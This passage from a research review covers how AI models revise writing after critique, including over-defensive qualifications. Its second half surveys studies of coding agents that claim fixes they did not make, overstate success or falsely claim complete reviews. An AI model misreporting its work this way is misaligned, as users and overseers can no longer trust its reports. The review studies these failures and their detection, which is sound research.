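Retracting a claim is an improvement if the claim was too strong. To find out how often this was the case, two PhD students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from the revisions in which Astra had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The automatic coder had marked 46 of these claims as retracted. The students worked independently, without knowing which model had written the revisions, and their agreement on the questions about claims ranged from a kappa of 0.69 to 0.78.

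The two students agreed that Astra had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to claims they both considered overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all 4 changes to claims they both considered supported to be unnecessary. The other changed claims were mostly explanations of why a result had occurred, which the papers' data could neither confirm nor refute, or claims on which the students disagreed.

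The students also called fewer changes retractions than the coder did. Both students judged only 18 claims to have been retracted, and they considered 13 of those retractions warranted and one unnecessary. Counting only those 18 would lower Astra's retraction rate for this request from 9.5% to about 4%.

This is good evidence that Astra's retractions were usually justified. It is not good evidence that Astra can tell sound claims from overstated ones, because the sample was mostly apparent retractions and so can't show how many supported claims Astra left unchanged.

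The added qualifications did worse. The students checked 60 of them, 36 by Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

People also add caveats after peer review. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared 446 reports of randomised trials before and after review. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87, but the use of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" barely changed. In the two papers that the researchers read closely, reviewers asked authors to tone down some statements and to make others less speculative, so a model that only weakens claims would follow only part of that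 advice.

### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

Liao and colleagues next compared polished paragraphs with revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 68 to 72 pairs from each of four models. On a ten-point scale, Astra's more defensive versions scored 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 higher for soundness, even though the AI reviewers complained more often that these versions were too cautious.

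The two versions also differed in other ways, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions by the four models. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points and soundness scores by 1.12. The qualifications therefore probably contributed to the revisions' scores, but the cuts also shortened the text, and scores fell most where Grok had removed the most words.

Four senior PhD students then read Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs. Each student saw ten polished paragraphs and ten defensive ones, and never both versions of the same paragraph. They rated the defensive versions less easy to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and their authors less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5), but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

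This disagreement comes partly from the questions. The AI reviewers judged whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which favours narrow claims, while the students rated the experience of reading. The students weren't asked to score soundness, and they might also have preferred the cautious versions on that. Clarity is the closest comparison, and the two groups did disagree on it. Both AI reviewers rated Astra's defensive versions clearer, by 0.8 and 1.6 points out of 10. With only four readers, the disagreement could still reflect individual tastes.

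AI reviewers do not reward caution in general. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and a tentative one, keeping the content the same. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the tentative version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores.

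The two results are compatible if AI reviewers reward an explicit limit on a claim but mark down a hesitant tone. A bold claim may also look unsupported in an isolated paragraph but not in a full paper that contains the evidence. Testing Liao and colleagues' revisions inside the papers the paragraphs came from would help distinguish between these explanations.

An AI reviewer's preferences matter more when its comments also guide the revision. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer comments on a rejected paper, an AI scientist revises it, and the reviewer scores the result. Papers improved more with reviews than with a fixed request to revise, and a separate AI reviewer also gave later versions higher scores. The second reviewer makes it less likely that the gains reflect one reviewer's quirks, but both reviewers could still favor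 redundant qualifications.

### Other shifts in meaning and stance

Models often strengthen claims when nobody asks them to check those claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The larger GPT-5.4 was an exception. When it rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered certainty in 31% of cases and raised it in 15%, which suggests that some GPT models lean towards caution even when they aren't revising for a reviewer.

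Requests that invite persuasion strengthen claims instead. In a preliminary test on invented paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make cautious text "more polished and compelling", and all 45 revisions overstated the evidence. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied political paragraphs by 1,501 people. On 100-point scales, readers who did not know which versions involved AI rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when AI had helped. The writers could edit the AI's text but did so only 23% of the time, so many would probably leave a change in the strength of a claim uncorrected.

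Abdulhai and colleagues studied something closer to critique-guided revision. They gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars with an expert's written comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions, made before ChatGPT. The models made larger changes than the students did, and moved the essays in a shared direction, which the researchers describe as towards support for self-driving cars, while the students' changes went in different directions. Their measure compares overall similarity of meaning but is also sensitive to style, so the evidence for a change of stance comes mainly from individual examples.

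In their separate experiment, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were about 69% more common among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one. This resembles the loss of position in Liao and colleagues' study. But the participants here chose how much to rely on the model, and people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

Instructions to preserve the author's position help only partly. In Belem and colleagues' study, adding several such instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so they roughly cancelled out on average, but individual claims still changed. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) found that telling a model to avoid defensive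 writing removed only some of it. Giving the model only the most likely objections, and confining its responses to them, also reduced defensive writing.

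## Fixes claimed but not made: records and tests from software review

When a model falsely says that it has added the follow-up time to a trial summary, the critic has to reread the summary to find out. Such claims are easier to check in software projects, because sites such as GitHub store the reviewer's comment, the reply, every version of the code and often the test results. Coding agents also leave a log of the files they opened and the commands they ran. Researchers can compare an agent's account of its work with this log, and can sometimes run the program to see whether the fix works.

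Most studies of agents' reports cover all kinds of coding work, not only responses to review comments. Their rates therefore combine false claims of fixes with other false claims.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent that opens a pull request also writes its description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* scored 23,247 of these descriptions, by five agents, on three rough signs of a mismatch: whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. It flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%), with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

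On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat above 1.7%. More seriously, the score can't detect a false claim about what the code does. If an agent says it fixed a crash, edits a plausible file and adds a test, the description will look accurate even if the program still crashes.

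The annotators also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain, which is the closest match to a fix claimed but not made. Another 22.0% had descriptions that omitted important changes, and 18.8% had placeholder text. Some of the missing changes may be unfinished work rather than work falsely reported as finished, since the paper advises reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

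Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Unfinished work could also explain this gap, since a reviewer would reject an empty change whatever its description said.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions of their changes are generally close in meaning to the changes themselves. This is consistent with the mismatches above, because similarity of meaning mostly reflects whether two texts concern the same subject. "Fixed the date parser" would be close in meaning to an edit to the date parser whether or not the edit fixed anything.

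### Claims checked against the agent's log

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared individual claims in 435 work reports with the session logs. Each report came from a different coding session that a developer had chosen to share. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. The lack of a test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful.

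Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The paper's detection results imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one kind.

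| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent put a drop-down menu in one form and said that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text boxes |
| Misreported action or result | 13.3% | An agent listed a chart button among seven places it had updated with a tooltip, but had only imported the code for it |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without evidence that isolated it as the cause |
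| Work credited to the wrong place or version | 8.3% | An agent said that a fix was "already on that PR", but the project had merged the pull request over an hour before the fix existed |

The tooltip is a claimed fix in the strictest sense because the claim misreported what the agent did. Only 13 of the 339 claims did this. More often, the agent had edited something, but the edit was incomplete, in the wrong place or ineffective.

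In one session, a user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to set them up and said the tables would now exist before the program looked for them. After a restart, the user saw the same errors. The set-up routine was discarding every instruction because each one began with a comment. Finding this fault required running the program, because comparing the agent's message with the changed lines would only have shown that the new code was there.

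These examples favour problems that users run into, because nobody challenges a false claim they haven't noticed. The proportions may differ among unnoticed claims. The challenged claims came from a larger study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which has the same limitation. In 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. This share grew over time while the episodes became less common overall. Agents did not necessarily make more false reports, because the share would also grow if their other faults declined faster than their false reports.

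In 286 cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

A model can do much of the checking. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra each report, its log and instructions based on their list of common false claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. With the fuller instructions, it flagged an agent's claim that a page had "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. The same team designed the instructions and labelled the claims, so the model might agree less with other annotators'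 labels.

### Separating false reports from honest failures

An agent can fail to fix a problem without saying anything false. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin that kept hanging and tested it with a simulated client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung again. In the faithful version that the researchers suggest, the agent reports the test result and says that start-up in the real program still needs to be checked. The repair would have failed either way, but the user would have known what was uncertain.

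An agent can also do the work correctly but misreport it. One agent correctly created four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen only to 10. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the work and the report separately. They would also include overly cautious reports in the comparison, because a score that penalised only false claims would favour agents that claim almost nothing.

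In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code, all small enough to read in full, and to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if the agent's log contained even one distinctive line from it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread.

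Another model then compared each incomplete review's report with the list of unread files. Overall, 19.6% of these reports disclosed that files were unread, 27.5% didn't mention it, and 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
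| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |

Grok made few explicit false claims but usually did not mention the gap, so counting only false statements would make it look far more honest than it was.

The false claims mattered to anyone relying on the reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, although they had warned the reader that the review was incomplete.

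These agents reviewed files rather than revising them, so their false claims were about what they had read. The researchers chose large sets of files with scattered evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in easier work.

AI companies now track misreported work themselves and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour found in coding work. According to a blog post by Digital Applied (2026), the Claude Fable 5 card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

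Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs in Smyth and colleagues' experiment. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right, but a model that does well on one test of honest reporting evidently won't necessarily do well on another. OpenAI had earlier reported reducing false claims by its o3 model through training that rewarded it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, admitted that their review was incomplete in only 14 of 219 such cases.

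None of these studies measured how often an agent reports a review comment as addressed when it isn't. Their rates are shares of different things (pull requests, developer objections, work reports and incomplete reviews), so they can't be compared directly or averaged to estimate that frequency.

### A changed line is not a repair

GitHub can mark a review comment as outdated when the code under it changes, and people can close the discussion thread. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows how these recorded statuses can be misleading about whether a concern was resolved.

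In Alenezi's main example, the function `parse_quantity` should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four changes. One scoring method treats the comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed, and another reruns the reviewer's example.

| Version | What changed | Problem fixed? | Changed-lines rule | Test with −3 |
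|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | No | Open | Fails |
| 1 | Only the formatting | No | Resolved | Fails |
| 2 | The function rejects negatives but accepts zero | No | Resolved | Passes |
| 3 | A helper function rejects both | Yes | Resolved | Passes |
| 4 | A change to the helper lets zero through again | No | Resolved | Passes |

The changed-lines rule counts a cosmetic edit as a fix. The test with −3 avoids that mistake, but a partial correction passes it. Neither method detects a problem that returns in the last version.

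Alenezi then tested these methods on 441 synthetic histories, made by combining prepared versions of 12 small Python programs. No developer or model revised the code in response to the comments. A full set of tests, run on every version, showed that the problem was still present in 631 of the cases checked. The changed-lines rule marked 460 of these (72.9%) as resolved.

That figure depends heavily on which changes Alenezi put into the histories. Purely cosmetic edits account for 194 of the errors, and excluding those cases would lower the rate to 61%. The study shows how the rule fails, but it can't show how often that would happen on GitHub.

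Another method ran three tests but stopped checking once they had all passed, so it could not detect any of the 155 cases in which a repaired problem returned. Rerunning the three tests after later changes caught 80% of these cases, while rerunning only the reviewer's example caught 45%. Repeated checks therefore help much less if the test covers only part of the problem. Research agents often lost earlier fixes in later rounds, so a study of long reports that checked each fix only once would also miss problems that returned.

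To write a good test, someone also has to decide what the comment means. Alenezi had an AI agent write a second set of tests from the comments and the original code, without seeing the first set. The two sets disagreed on 92 of 1,284 cases. In one comment, for example, the request for email addresses with a "dotted domain" left it unclear whether a domain could end in a dot.

### Sorting comments before counting fixes

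Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, scored 5,652 comments from GitHub projects. Four AI tools wrote 4,486 of them, and people wrote the rest. Developers made most of the revisions, so the study shows how to score responses to comments but doesn't show how well models revise.

For the scoring, GPT-4.1 first excluded comments that made no specific request, such as praise and vague advice like "Suggest to test thoroughly". For the remaining comments, o3-mini compared the reviewed code with the version that the project finally accepted, and judged whether the developer had addressed all, some or none of the requests.

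| Who wrote the comments | Comments | No specific request | Unaddressed or unclear | Partly addressed | Fully addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40% | 55% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 20% | 79% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 23% | 58% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6% | 88% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| People | 1,166 | 20% | 21% | 4.0% | 56.0% |

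Developers at least partly addressed 60% of comments from people and 19% of those from CodeRabbit's tool. Among comments that contained a specific request, the rates were about 75% and 25%. A study that didn't first exclude the other comments would treat a developer's failure to act on "Amazing!" as a missed request.

Sun and colleagues call comments that pass the first stage "valid", meaning specific enough to act on but not necessarily correct. So when a developer rightly ignores a specific but mistaken comment, it counts as unaddressed. This could explain some of the gap between people and the AI tools.

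Sun and colleagues tested the classifier on only 150 hand-labelled comments, all on files that later changed. It gave 86.1% of them the correct label out of six, and correctly classified about 91% as addressed or not addressed by the developer.

The 97% accuracy they report for the full set is higher because it includes 3,691 comments on files that never changed. They automatically count these comments as not addressed and assume this is always right. But a developer can fix a problem by editing a different file, just as the last change to `parse_quantity` broke the function by altering its helper. The models also only read the code, so they could count a comment as fully addressed when the fix looked right but didn't work.

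### Closed threads and open ones

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, scored 54,713 review comments by three AI agents. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. By this measure, the resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

In the paper, about 88% of resolved comments concerned functional defects, meaning features that are missing or don't work properly (1,100 of 1,242 for Codex and 4,006 of 4,554 for Cursor). The paper describes these percentages as resolution rates, but calculating how often developers resolved comments about functional defects would also require the number of those comments left unresolved.

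The gap between Copilot's 72.9% and the 19% for the best AI tool in Sun and colleagues' study isn't evidence that AI reviewers improved. The studies cover different tools and projects, and the Copilot figure counts closed threads, while Sun and colleagues checked for changes in the code. A developer can close a thread after fixing the problem, after deciding that the comment was wrong, or just to clear the page.

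The person who closes a thread often has an interest in closing it. The author of the code under review closed about 84% of the resolved threads, a figure calculated from the paper's tables. GitHub has since introduced automatic closing of comments by Copilot, and Alenezi notes that its method for deciding when to close them is not public.

An open thread doesn't prove that the problem remains, either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which the developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion or said the problem was fixed, but nobody had closed the thread. Few unresolved comments get any reply, so this share may not apply to the rest. In another 67 threads, developers rejected the comment because it was wrong.
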